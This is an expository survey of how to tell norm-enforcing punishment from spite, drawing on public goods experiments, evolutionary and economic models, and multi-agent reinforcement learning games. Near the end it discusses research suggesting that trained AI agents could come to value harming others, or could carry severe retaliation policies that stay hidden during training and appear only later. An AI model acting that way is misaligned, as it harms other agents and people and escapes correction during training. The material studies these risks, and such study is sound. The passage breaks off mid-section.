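# Telling norm-enforcing punishment from spiteful harm in multi-agent learning systems

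## Costly punishment in public goods games and in reinforcement learning

Costly punishment is an action that lowers the payoff of both its target and the agent who takes it. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it because it can keep a group cooperating. If members punish those who take the group's benefits without helping to produce them, free riding stops being worthwhile. Punishment is enforcement when it depends on a breach of the group's rule and makes breaches less attractive. The same action can also serve spite, a preference for lowering another's payoff for its own sake, and it can fall on members who did nothing wrong. Computer scientists face the same problem when they train several artificial agents in an environment where the agents can hurt one another, because an agent that learns to do so may be sustaining cooperation or destroying it.

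### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on costly punishment comes from a laboratory exercise called the public goods game. Four players each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24, while the fourth, who kept the original 20, ends with 44. Had all four contributed, the pot would have held 80 and each would have ended with 32. The contributors are cooperators: they bear a cost for the group's benefit. The fourth player is a defector, or free rider, and ends with 12 more tokens than if they had contributed. That gain is the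 same whatever the others do, because the defector avoids losing 0.6 on each of 20 tokens. If all the players care only about their own tokens, they will contribute nothing and each will finish with 20.

Now add a second stage. The players see what everyone contributed, and each may buy punishment points against any of the others. A point costs the buyer 1 token and removes 3 from the target. If $c_i$ is player $i$'s contribution and $p_{ij}$ the number of points that $i$ assigns to $j$, then player $i$ ends with

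$$20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_j c_j - \sum_j p_{ij} - 3\sum_j p_{ji}.$$

Four points remove 12 tokens, which reduces the free rider's earnings from 44 to 32, the same amount contributing would have earned. If the free rider receives more than four points in total, from one punisher or several, free riding earns less than contributing. For example, five points leave the free rider with 29 tokens.

Aiming the same five points at a contributor reverses the incentive. The table compares what a player earns by giving and by keeping when all three partners contribute everything.

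| Where the five points fall | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes 0 | Gain from free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 32 | 44 | 12 |
| On the player, for contributing nothing | 32 | 29 | −3 |
| On the player, for contributing | 17 | 44 | 27 |

The punisher pays the same price and does the same damage in the last two rows. Only the target's earlier conduct differs, and this determines whether the punishment supports contributions or drives them out.

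Even punishment aimed at a free rider lowers the group's total earnings in the rounds when it is used. With one free rider, the four players earn a total of 116 tokens in a round. Five punishment points cost the punishers 5 tokens and the target 15, which reduces the total to 96. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than the original 116 and recovers the loss in two rounds.

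### What people do with the option

Sigmund's 2007 review *Punish or perish?* explains why purely selfish players would never punish. A player who wants only to maximise income will not pay to fine anyone, so the threat of a fine is empty and players contribute nothing in the first stage, just as they would without punishment.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in an experiment published in 2002. Groups played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and the experimenters formed new groups after every round so that nobody met the same partner twice. This removed the obvious selfish motive for punishing, because if a free rider reformed, the benefit would go to strangers. People still punished, and mostly punished defectors. According to Sigmund, average contributions were slightly above 50% of the endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it. The gap widened over repeated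 rounds as contributions fell without punishment and rose with it.

Sigmund says contributions under punishment eventually reach almost 100%, whether or not groups stay together. That seems too high for groups of strangers. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, report that in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players who could punish contributed 95% of their endowment when they kept the same partners, but only 60 to 70% when they met just once. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, also reported that players punished more the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

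Willingness to punish is common. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) ran the game at the same stakes as the worked case, with 182 male volunteers from a German university and new groups each round. Over six rounds, 75.3% of the volunteers paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. This figure excludes antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, which is frequent in some societies.

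Contributions decay without punishment even though many people are willing to cooperate. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher trace the decline to people who give more when they expect others to give more, but who on average give less than they expect from others. In their illustration, players who expect contributions of 80% give 50% themselves, then lower their expectation to 50% and give about 30%. In the basic game, a player can respond to a free rider only by withholding tokens, which hurts the other contributors just as much, whereas punishment can target the free rider alone. Fehr and Fischbacher note that, in theory, even a minority willing to punish can then discipline a selfish majority.

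### Higher contributions, uncertain welfare

A group can contribute more and still end up poorer after paying for punishment. Experiments had produced conflicting results for years on whether punishment leaves groups better or worse off, and most varied only one or two features of the game at a time. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, number of rounds, the cost of punishment and whether players could talk. They ran 360 experimental conditions with 7,100 participants, pairing each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that did not.

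Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. Alsobay and colleagues measured welfare on a scale where 0 is a group's earnings when nobody contributes and 1 is its earnings when everybody contributes fully. The group in the worked example, with one free rider, scores 0.75, but 0.33 in the round when it spends five points on punishing. Punishment lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. A second, preregistered wave of games showed a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

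The effect of punishment on welfare varied widely around the averages, from a 43% gain in some settings to a 44% loss in others. Both figures come from the first wave, in which the researchers ran each condition only once and had to pool similar conditions to estimate effects. The 44% loss is better supported, because the second wave, with 8 to 12 repetitions per condition, reproduced it. The largest gain in the second wave was 29%.

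Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of the outcome, more than three times as important as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only where players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues conjecture that talking lets a group agree on what it expects of its members, which reduces arbitrary or retaliatory punishment. The ratio of a punishment's damage to its cost had almost no predictive value, although it looks decisive in the arithmetic above. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the results, 53 of them academics, did better than the researchers' statistical model.

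The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. One of its leaders, Abdullah Almaatouq, cautioned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is a large gap between such stylised games and real settings. Still, the result shows that higher contributions after punishment is introduced do not establish that the punishment benefited the group.

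### Who pays for the punishing

Punishment has its own free-rider problem. Suppose the earlier group with one defector now stays together. If five punishment points persuade the defector to contribute, each of the other three members goes from 24 tokens a round to 32. Even those who bought no points gain the 8 tokens, so each would prefer that someone else did the punishing. An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

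Sigmund considers an evolving population in which successful strategies spread. When nearly everyone punishes, defectors do badly and cannot spread. But a player who contributes and never punishes does as well as the punishers when there are no defectors, and better whenever one appears, because punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs. Such players slowly multiply until too few punishers remain to hold defectors back, and defectors then displace both kinds of contributor. The punishers cannot easily return, because a few of them among many defectors would lose too much by punishing them all.

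People could also punish the non-punishers, but then someone must punish those who fail to do that, and so on, with the same temptation at every level. When Sigmund wrote, experimenters had failed to find people punishing non-punishers.

### Agents that learn by reward

Human punishers in laboratory experiments feel anger and have a sense of fairness, but an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning need not start with either. Such an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and training adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. When several agents learn together, each one's reward can depend on what all of them do, so each agent's surroundings change as the others learn.

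Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used reinforcement learning to study the conflict between private and common interest. They argued that cooperation in real dilemmas usually extends over time, unlike the single choice to put tokens in a pot, so "cooperative" describes a policy rather than any one action. They trained agents on two simple video games, one about gathering fruit and one about pack hunting, and found that conflict could emerge from competition over shared resources. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied groups of independent learners sharing a resource they could exhaust, and how sustainable use related to inequality and to some agents excluding others.

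*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, builds on this work. It covers both public goods and shared resources, and gives each agent only a partial view of its surroundings. To show that a game poses a dilemma, researchers plot the average reward of a cooperating agent and of a defecting agent against the number of other agents that cooperate. In the token game, when $l$ others contribute, a contributor earns $8(l+1)$ tokens and a free rider earns $20+8l$, so the plot shows two parallel lines 12 tokens apart. In a video game, researchers have to estimate the lines from play.

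Punishment appears in two grid games from this early period, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river. Agents cannot harvest while cleaning, so free riders stay among the apples and leave the river to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and agents that pick too greedily leave the ground permanently bare. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes versions in which each agent can also fire a "fining beam". Each shot reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and that of any agent it hits by 50. The target thus loses 50 times as much as the shooter, compared with 3 times in the token game.

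In both games, an agent can fire the beam at any other agent, not just free riders. An agent in training will try the beam more or less at random and keep using it only if the shots lead to reward. Hitting an idle agent in Cleanup might eventually get that agent to clean the river, but the benefit arrives late and goes to everyone, while the shooter alone loses reward, and loses it immediately. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, and it makes enforcement hard to learn. A shot that leaves more apples for the shooter can bring reward quickly, and can bring just as much when the target is the agent that has been cleaning. Such a shot is instrumental harm, meaning harm done to gain something else.

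Designers can change these incentives with a shaping reward, which they add to the environment's reward to steer what an agent learns. A shaping reward for punishment could address the second-order problem, but it would also encourage agents to punish cooperators unless it depended on what the target did. For example, if a designer adds 2 for every hit, a hit that would have lowered the agent's reward by 1 now raises it by 1, whether the target is a defector or a cooperator.

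Paying human punishers carries a similar risk. In the first experiment of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, with 950 participants, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. In most conditions, a third player could then remove $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared. Some of the first players knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing, and the bonus destabilised cooperation. One plausible reason is that players gain little by sharing if they expect a paid punisher to punish them whether or not they share.

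Suppose two agents in Cleanup each fire at another agent. One targets an agent that has not cleaned the river all game, and the other targets an agent that has just cleaned it. Both shots lower the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so the action alone does not distinguish punishment from spite.

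## What separates enforcement from spite: the target, the condition and the aim

The target alone doesn't show whether the two shots in Cleanup were enforcement or spite. The agent that hit an idler may fire at everyone it meets, and the agent that hit a cleaner may have misidentified it as an idler or fired to get the apples beside it. To tell enforcement from spite, we need to know whom the harm fell on, what it depended on, and what the agent aimed to achieve. Most of the terms researchers use cover only one of these.

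### Whom the harm falls on, and what it depends on

Antisocial punishment is punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) note in *Homo homini lupus?* that this definition refers only to the target, not to the effect on the group. Other researchers have called the same behaviour "spiteful" or "perverse", which suggests a motive that is not part of the definition. Antisocial punishment does not necessarily harm the group either. Players usually do not know who punished them, so a high contributor may think the fine was deserved and contribute more. In 12 of the 16 participant pools in one cross-cultural experiment, receiving antisocial punishment was not associated with lower contributions afterwards.

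Punishment is misdirected if the target followed the rule in force. Suppose a group playing the token game expects everyone to contribute at least 10 of their 20 tokens. If a player who gave 5 punishes another who gave 5, the punishment is antisocial but not misdirected, because the target broke the rule. A player who gave 20 and punishes someone who gave 12 does not punish antisocially, but the punishment is misdirected because 12 tokens satisfy the rule. The two measures agree in every case only if the rule is to contribute at least as much as the punisher did.

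Enforcement requires more than hitting the right targets. An agent that fires at everybody hits plenty of defectors and enforces nothing, because defecting makes no difference to the chance of a hit. Let $p$ be the probability that a rule-breaker suffers a punishment, $q$ the probability that a rule-keeper does, $D$ the damage and $g$ the gain from breaking the rule. Breaking it stops paying when

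$$D(p-q) > g.$$

In the earlier example, five punishment points removed 15 tokens and free riding gained 12, so $p-q$ must exceed 0.8 for punishment to deter free riding. Even if punishers fine every free rider, free riding still earns more than contributing when they also fine more than one contributor in five.

Biologists often use a stricter definition, by Clutton-Brock and Parker, which *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) sets out in three parts: one individual cheats another, the victim accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher, who gains overall. Punishment in Fehr and Gächter's groups of strangers does not meet the last condition, because any improvement in a free rider's behaviour benefited people the punisher would not meet again. It still made free riding less worthwhile, which is all that enforcement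 requires.

Retaliation depends instead on whether the target harmed the agent. When that harm broke a rule, as theft does, retaliation can enforce the rule. But a free rider that harms an agent for fining it is also retaliating, and if the rule permits fines, that retaliation is misdirected. Groups in which free riders reliably retaliate may have less enforcement, because punishers lose more by punishing.

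### Four motives written as utilities

The target and the condition describe an agent's conduct, while the aim concerns what the agent values, which a utility function can state exactly. Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the payoffs of agents $i$ and $j$, and $B_j$ equals 1 if $j$ broke the rule in force and 0 otherwise. The positive constants $s$, $v$ and $e$ measure the strength of each motive. The last column applies the formulas to a punishment point that costs 1 token and removes 3.

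| Motive | Utility of agent $i$ | When $i$ buys a point against $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | $\pi_i$ | If it expects more than 1 token in return |
| Unconditional spite | $\pi_i - s\,\pi_j$ | Whoever $j$ is, if $s > 1/3$ |
| Vengefulness | $\pi_i - v\,B_j\,\pi_j$ | If $j$ broke the rule and $v > 1/3$ |
| Envy | $\pi_i - e\,\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,\,0)$ | If $j$ is well ahead and $e > 1/2$ |

A spiteful agent loses 1 token by punishing and values the target's loss of 3 at $3s$, so it punishes when $3s$ exceeds 1. An envious agent cares about the gap between itself and the target, which shrinks by only 2 because the punisher also loses a token, so it punishes when $2e$ exceeds 1. Both thresholds fall when the punisher loses less relative to the target. With Cleanup's fining beam, any $s$ above 1/50 is enough.

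An agent that cares only about its own payoff can still harm others. It will fine a defector if the defector's later compliance raises the agent's payoff by more than imposing the fine lowers it, and it will disable a cooperator if that frees up enough apples. Both acts are instrumental harm, and neither requires the agent to care whether the other agent ends up worse off.

Envy is easy to mistake for a concern with rules. In the token game, before any punishment, a player has more tokens than another exactly when it contributed less. An envious contributor therefore punishes free riders and leaves more generous players alone, just as a vengeful one might. But the two can punish by different amounts. In the earlier example, a contributor has 24 tokens and the free rider has 44. Ten punishment points bring both to 14, and the envious player stops there. The vengeful player in the table has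 no such stopping point, because its utility keeps rising as the free rider's payoff falls.

The resemblance also disappears once someone is ahead for an innocent reason. An envious agent still targets a player who starts with 40 tokens and contributes all that the rule demands. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) describes this feature of Fehr and Schmidt's model, the best-known economic model of inequality aversion. An agent in that model is spiteful when behind, whatever the other did to get ahead. It is also altruistic when ahead, which the simpler formula above leaves out. *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello) reports that chimpanzees retaliate against thieves but not against others who merely end up better off.

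### Three meanings of spite

Biologists call an act spiteful if it lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the actor and the target, whatever either of them feels. Natural selection favours a social behaviour when $-C + RB > 0$, where $C$ is the reproductive success the actor loses, $B$ is what the recipient gains and $R$ is their genetic relatedness. Spite has a positive $C$ and a negative $B$, so selection can favour it only when $R$ is negative, meaning that the target is less genetically similar to the actor than those who benefit from the target's loss.

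Much harm that looks spiteful does not meet this definition. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) re-examined a model in which animals hold larger territories than they need and so keep others out. Earlier theorists had called this spite, but Patel and colleagues classed it as selfish because they showed that the territory holder gains when its offspring face less competition. In a well-mixed population of $N$ individuals, the one doing the harm receives a fraction $1/N$ of the benefit from reduced competition, which is a quarter in a population of four and one hundredth in a population of a hundred. When a small group of learning agents compete for the same apples, each has a similar reason to disable the others.

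Economists put spite in the preferences instead. In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, player $i$ maximises

$$u_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\,u_j,$$

where $u$ is money earned and $a_i$, between −1 and 1, is the player's own regard for others. A negative $a_i$ makes the player spiteful. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, lets the player's regard for an opponent depend on how kind that opponent seems to be. With $\lambda=0$ the weight is fixed, and a negative $a_i$ gives the formula for unconditional spite in the table above.

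Levine tested the fixed version on the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The middle group had to be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for $7, which would leave them $3. With a fixed weight, this requires $3+7a=0$, or $a=-3/7$. But players that spiteful should demand $7 rather than the $6 this group demanded, because given how often others accepted, a $7 demand would be worth 3.71 to them and a $6 demand only 3.43. Levine therefore needed a positive $\lambda$ and settled on 0.45. The corresponding population is 20% spiteful ($a=-0.9$), 52% mildly spiteful ($a=-0.22$) and 28% altruistic ($a=0.29$).

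In the token game, these estimates imply that a mildly spiteful player puts a weight of about −0.22 on a stranger of average type, which is too weak to justify buying a point. The weight is −0.43 against someone the player believes to be highly spiteful, which is enough to buy, and only −0.06 against a known altruist. A highly spiteful player would punish even a known altruist, with a weight of −0.53. The exact figures deserve little trust because they rest mainly on 130 ultimatum demands, but the ultimatum data count against treating most people's willingness to harm as a constant. Levine's players also differ from vengeful ones because they respond to the kind of person they think they face, not to whether that person broke a rule.

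The definition of spite most relevant to AI comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. Under this definition, an agent is spiteful if, "at least under some conditions", it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers a general wish to harm others, a wish to harm members of a particular group, and vengefulness. It excludes an agent that punishes only for what the punishment achieves.

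Frustrating a preference is broader than reducing a payoff. If agent $j$ cares about agent $k$, another agent can frustrate $j$ by harming $k$ without changing $j$'s own payoff. In a game where each agent wants only its own reward, the two are equivalent.

Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as spite, even in an agent that harms only wrongdoers, because of its effect in a conflict. Suppose a fight would destroy 10 units of value for each side. An agent that cares only about its own payoff counts this as a loss of 10. An agent that puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff counts it as a loss of 5, so it has less reason to settle. A vengeful agent with the same weight also counts a loss of 5 once it believes the other side has wronged it, and that belief may be mistaken.

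The biological definition can classify a single shot differently from the other two. Suppose a shot in Cleanup takes 1 reward from the shooter and 50 from the target, and frees five apples for the shooter. A biologist counting total reward would call it selfish. Under the economic definition and that of Macé and colleagues, it is spiteful if the shooter valued the target's loss as well as the apples. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* similarly separates evolutionary spite from psychological spite.

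### Two questions that cross

An agent may harm a target that broke the rule or one that didn't, and it may or may not want the harm for its own sake. These two distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations, shown here with examples from Cleanup, where the rule is that everyone takes a turn at cleaning.

| | The agent wants the harm for itself | The agent wants something the harm brings |
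|---|---|---|
| **The target broke the rule** | Vengefulness: it fires at an idler even when nothing can come of it | Deterrence: it fires at an idler because idlers who lose reward start to clean |
| **The target kept the rule** | Spite towards a cooperator: it fires at a cleaner because the cleaner loses 50 | Instrumental harm: it fires at a cleaner to take the apples nearby |

Enforcement has no cell of its own because either motive can produce it. A vengeful agent that reliably fires at idlers, and only at idlers, makes idling less worthwhile just as effectively as an agent that has worked out the benefits of punishing. Spite and useful punishment overlap in people too. Martínez and Maner found that more spiteful people were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour, and that a desire for retribution statistically accounted for the link.

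An agent can also fire at a rule-breaker for reasons unrelated to the rule. In Cleanup, an agent that wants apples may fire at whoever stands nearest to them, which will often be an idler because idlers stay among the apples. Some agents may want both the apples and the target's loss, in which case they would keep firing for a while after the apples were gone.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent secretly punishes a defector on the last move of a game, and the two will never meet again. The defector broke the rule, so the punishment has the right target. Whether it is enforcement depends on the agent's policy, not on this single act. If the agent punishes all defectors this way, defecting near it earns less reward, and a target that learns from reward may defect less elsewhere, even without knowing who punished it. If the target never acts again and nobody else finds out, this punishment deters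 no one. An agent that wanted only its own payoff and understood the situation would not have given up reward to punish. The punishment could come from vengefulness or from a habit learned in longer games. People are at least partly sensitive to secrecy. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes earlier work by Crockett and colleagues in which participants punished less when the target would not learn of the punishment.

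Punishment that hits a cooperator by mistake is misdirected, whatever the reason. It is also antisocial if the cooperator gave at least as much as the punisher, but it need not be spiteful. An agent with a poor view of the river may fire at a cleaner while trying to make idlers clean, and would stop if it had better information. A vengeful agent can make the same mistake, in which case it does want to harm the cleaner, but because of a false belief. Both errors raise $q$ and weaken enforcement, so a well-meant policy with many errors can damage cooperation as much as a hostile one.

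Punishing a second-order free rider, a player who contributes but fails to punish others, is enforcement if the rule requires members to share the burden of punishing as well as to contribute. If the rule requires only contributions, the punishment is misdirected. An observer who looks only at contributions will classify the punishment as antisocial whenever the target gave at least as much as the punisher, and so will mistake enforcement for hostility if the rule also requires punishing.

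Agents can also enforce harmful or pointless rules faithfully. As Raihani and Bshary note, theorists have shown that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group. Suppose a group fines anyone who contributes more than 5 tokens. A member who gives 5 and fines someone who gave 20 is both enforcing the group's rule and committing antisocial punishment, and may feel no ill will toward the target. Judging whether a punishment did any good therefore requires judging the rule as well.

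The last case is an agent that disables a rival to take its resources. An agent that shoots a cleaner to reach its apples would achieve its aim just as well if the cleaner walked away unharmed, and it would not shoot if the apples were already gone. The shot is therefore instrumental, however much it harms the cleaner. Training may not preserve this distinction. Macé and colleagues point out that when training selects the highest-scoring agent, an agent directly improves its chances by reducing the others' scores. A learner rewarded in this way could come to value the harm itself, and would then keep causing it where it brought no advantage.

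### Why a taste for punishing might pay

If each act of revenge leaves the avenger worse off, one would expect evolution, or training on reward, to remove vengefulness. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that it survives because anger commits people to punishments they would skip if they acted on calculation alone. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the argument.

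1. An agent does better if others expect it to punish them for cheating it.
2. Once someone has cheated it, punishing costs more than it seems to return.
3. An agent that weighs only those returns will therefore not punish, and others who foresee this will cheat.
4. An agent that wants to harm cheats for its own sake will punish despite the loss.
5. Others can tell which agents have this desire.
6. They therefore avoid cheating such agents, which seldom have to pay for punishing.
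7. The desire thus brings its owner more than it costs, so selection can preserve it.

*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) turns this reasoning into a game. A player can opt out, leaving both players with 0, or trust a partner. A partner who cooperates gives each of them 1. A partner who defects gets 2 and leaves the truster with −1. The truster can then give up $ch$ of their own payoff to inflict harm $h$ on the defector. A truster who cares only about payoff will not do this, so the partner would defect. The truster therefore opts out, and both get 0.

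Now give the truster a taste for vengeance that switches on only after betrayal and adds $v\ln h$ to utility. The logarithm means that each further unit of harm is worth less than the one before, so the avenger stops at a definite amount. After a defection it maximises

$$-1-ch+v\ln h,$$

which gives $h=v/c$ at a total cost of $v$. The defector ends with $2-v/c$, less than the 1 that cooperation would have brought, whenever $v>c$. At the token game's price, $c=1/3$, a taste of $v=0.4$ inflicts 1.2 units of harm and leaves the defector with 0.8. A partner who knows this cooperates. Both players earn 1, and the avenger pays nothing.

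*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) explains how a message alone could make such a threat believable. In its game, the first player can share, which gives the first player 7 and the second 13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept 3 while the first takes 17, or punish and leave both with 0. The second player's utility is $\pi_2-\theta F\pi_1$, where $\theta$ measures susceptibility to anger and $F$ is frustration, or how far the best payoff still available falls short of what the player expected. A player who expected 13 and can now get at most 3 has $F=10$, and prefers to punish if $\theta$ exceeds $3/170$, about 0.018. A player who expected the grab has $F=0$ and accepts. If both players take the second player's threat seriously, the second player comes to expect sharing, and would then be angry enough after a grab to carry out the threat. In the experiment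 that tested the model, threats increased costly punishment and deterred grabbing.

In this model, players get angry when they are disappointed, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A player with unreasonable expectations will be just as angry with someone who kept every rule. A preference that makes threats credible can therefore make unjust threats credible too.

### Objections to the commitment argument

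Several objections concern whether the taste could become established. A truster whose $v$ is above zero but below $c$ lowers its own payoff by taking revenge whenever a partner betrays it, yet deters nobody. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem, because selection pushes a weak taste back towards zero before it can become strong enough to help. In the long run of their later model, either vengeful and unvengeful players coexist and cooperation brings gains, or only the unvengeful survive and nobody gains. Vengefulness can therefore be useful, but it will not necessarily arise.

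Others may also be unable to recognise a vengeful agent. An agent that looks vengeful but avoids the losses of taking revenge would do better than a sincere one. Frank answered that emotions are hard to fake. Collins finds this unconvincing, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy, and adds that a calculating person may also punish or keep promises for the sake of reputation. Friedman and Singh (2004) argue that small groups can overcome both problems through norms about how vengeful their members should be.

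Artificial agents may be even harder to read. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when other players cannot observe them. Reinforcement learners can partly make up for not observing them by learning, from repeated losses, that idling near a certain agent gets them punished. But that agent must punish often enough for the others to learn, and the saving described in the sixth step comes only later.

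*Emotions as strategic signals* makes a more theoretical criticism, arguing that Frank's theory relies on "constrained maximisation". This is the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can adopt a disposition to cooperate and stick to it even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. Critics have attacked that idea severely. The criticism has less force against Friedman and Singh's game, where the avenger prefers revenge to the money and so does not act against its own preferences when it takes revenge.

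Even if deterrence explains where vengefulness came from, people's desire for revenge may not closely match how well revenge deters. Macé and colleagues draw on a 2019 review of revenge research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand. People deciding how severely to punish paid more attention to whether the punishment matched the offence than to whether it would prevent another. They took revenge on partners they knew they would not meet again. Vengeful people often felt less safe from future harm than others did. Undark (2018) raises the possibility that harming others for relative advantage evolved first, and that groups later used it to enforce cooperation.

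Revenge on a stranger is the weakest of these objections to Frank. A desire for revenge that vanished whenever there was nothing to deter would not work as a commitment, because a cheat could count on it vanishing. Excessive revenge is harder to defend. In Friedman and Singh's game, raising $v$ from 0.4 to 1.2 triples the harm without deterring anyone further. The stronger taste for revenge is worse for the avenger only if partners defect by accident. If they do so 5% of the time, the avenger loses an average of 0.06 per game instead of 0.02. If they never defect, the avenger loses nothing with either taste, so selection does not favor the milder one.

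Macé and colleagues describe the same danger in training. Agents may settle on cooperation backed by a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single defection forever. While everyone cooperates, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. They add that a desire to harm defectors may be simpler to learn than a calculation of how much punishment is useful. Such an agent could appear peaceful throughout training, then respond to a newcomer's first accidental breach with vastly disproportionate harm.

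## Experiments on whom people and animals punish, and why

Spite, vengefulness and envy can all lead a player to fine a free rider. To tell them apart, an experiment has to separate the offence, the offender's higher payoff and the offender's knowledge of the fine, which usually occur together. Several designs remove one of these at a time. Other experiments measure how often people punish cooperators, and the rate depended heavily on where the experiments were run.

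### Antisocial punishment in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) ran the token game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Payoffs and the price of punishment were the same as in the earlier examples, and players never learned who had punished them. To make the groups comparable, the researchers recruited students of similar age and class background, most of whom did not know one another.

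A punishment counted as antisocial whenever the target had given at least as much as the punisher. This broad category includes cases where one player who gave nothing fined another who gave nothing, perhaps hoping to make that player contribute.

Players punished free riders to a fairly similar degree in every city. In some cities they rarely fined people who had given at least as much as they had, which is called antisocial punishment, but in others they fined these people as harshly as they fined free riders. Most earlier research on punishment had come from places where antisocial punishment was rare.

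| City | Order of antisocial punishment (1 = least) | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 8 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 13 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 15 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 16 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. It nearly doubled them in Boston but had no effect in Athens or Muscat. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

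That correlation does not establish that antisocial punishment lowered contributions. Participants in cities with more of it already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been fined, so something else about those cities may have caused both the antisocial punishment and the low contributions. Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 groups while holding constant the city and the group's first-round contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per round, and each additional point of punishment for free riding with about 0.5 more. The link therefore holds between groups in the same city, but it is still a correlation.

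Antisocial punishment seems to do its damage largely by weakening free riders' response to fines. In cities where it was common, low contributors raised their contributions less after a fine. The condition $D(p-q)>g$ predicts this, because a free rider gains little by contributing more if contributors are fined too. The pattern also fits the finding by Sylwester and colleagues that, in most of these cities, antisocial fines were not associated with lower contributions from the people who received them.

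Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. Players who received more punishment in one round spent more on it in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and undetectable in the other seven. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives that their experiment cannot separate, including a desire for dominance, a wish to finish ahead, and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

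Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China scores poorly on democratic measures and still had relatively little. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) studied 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents and found several populations in which people were willing to punish excessive generosity, so the behaviour is not limited to students.

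The harm from antisocial punishment also depends on how contributions combine. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, worked in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found high levels of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, they found the same damage to cooperation as Herrmann and colleagues. But when the lowest contribution determined everyone's return, players punished less, contributions rose substantially and the groups were better off. One possible reason is that a single low contributor then lowers everyone's return, including that of people who might otherwise have punished generous contributors.

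Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested whether people who punish cooperators are enforcing whatever most people around them do. In their first experiment, 544 participants each played 25 scored rounds of a two-player game, with a new partner each time. A computer program made the partners cooperate in 60% of rounds for some participants and 40% for others, and the researchers told participants in advance which behaviour was more common. After each round, participants could spend up to 3 points to remove ten times as many from the partner.

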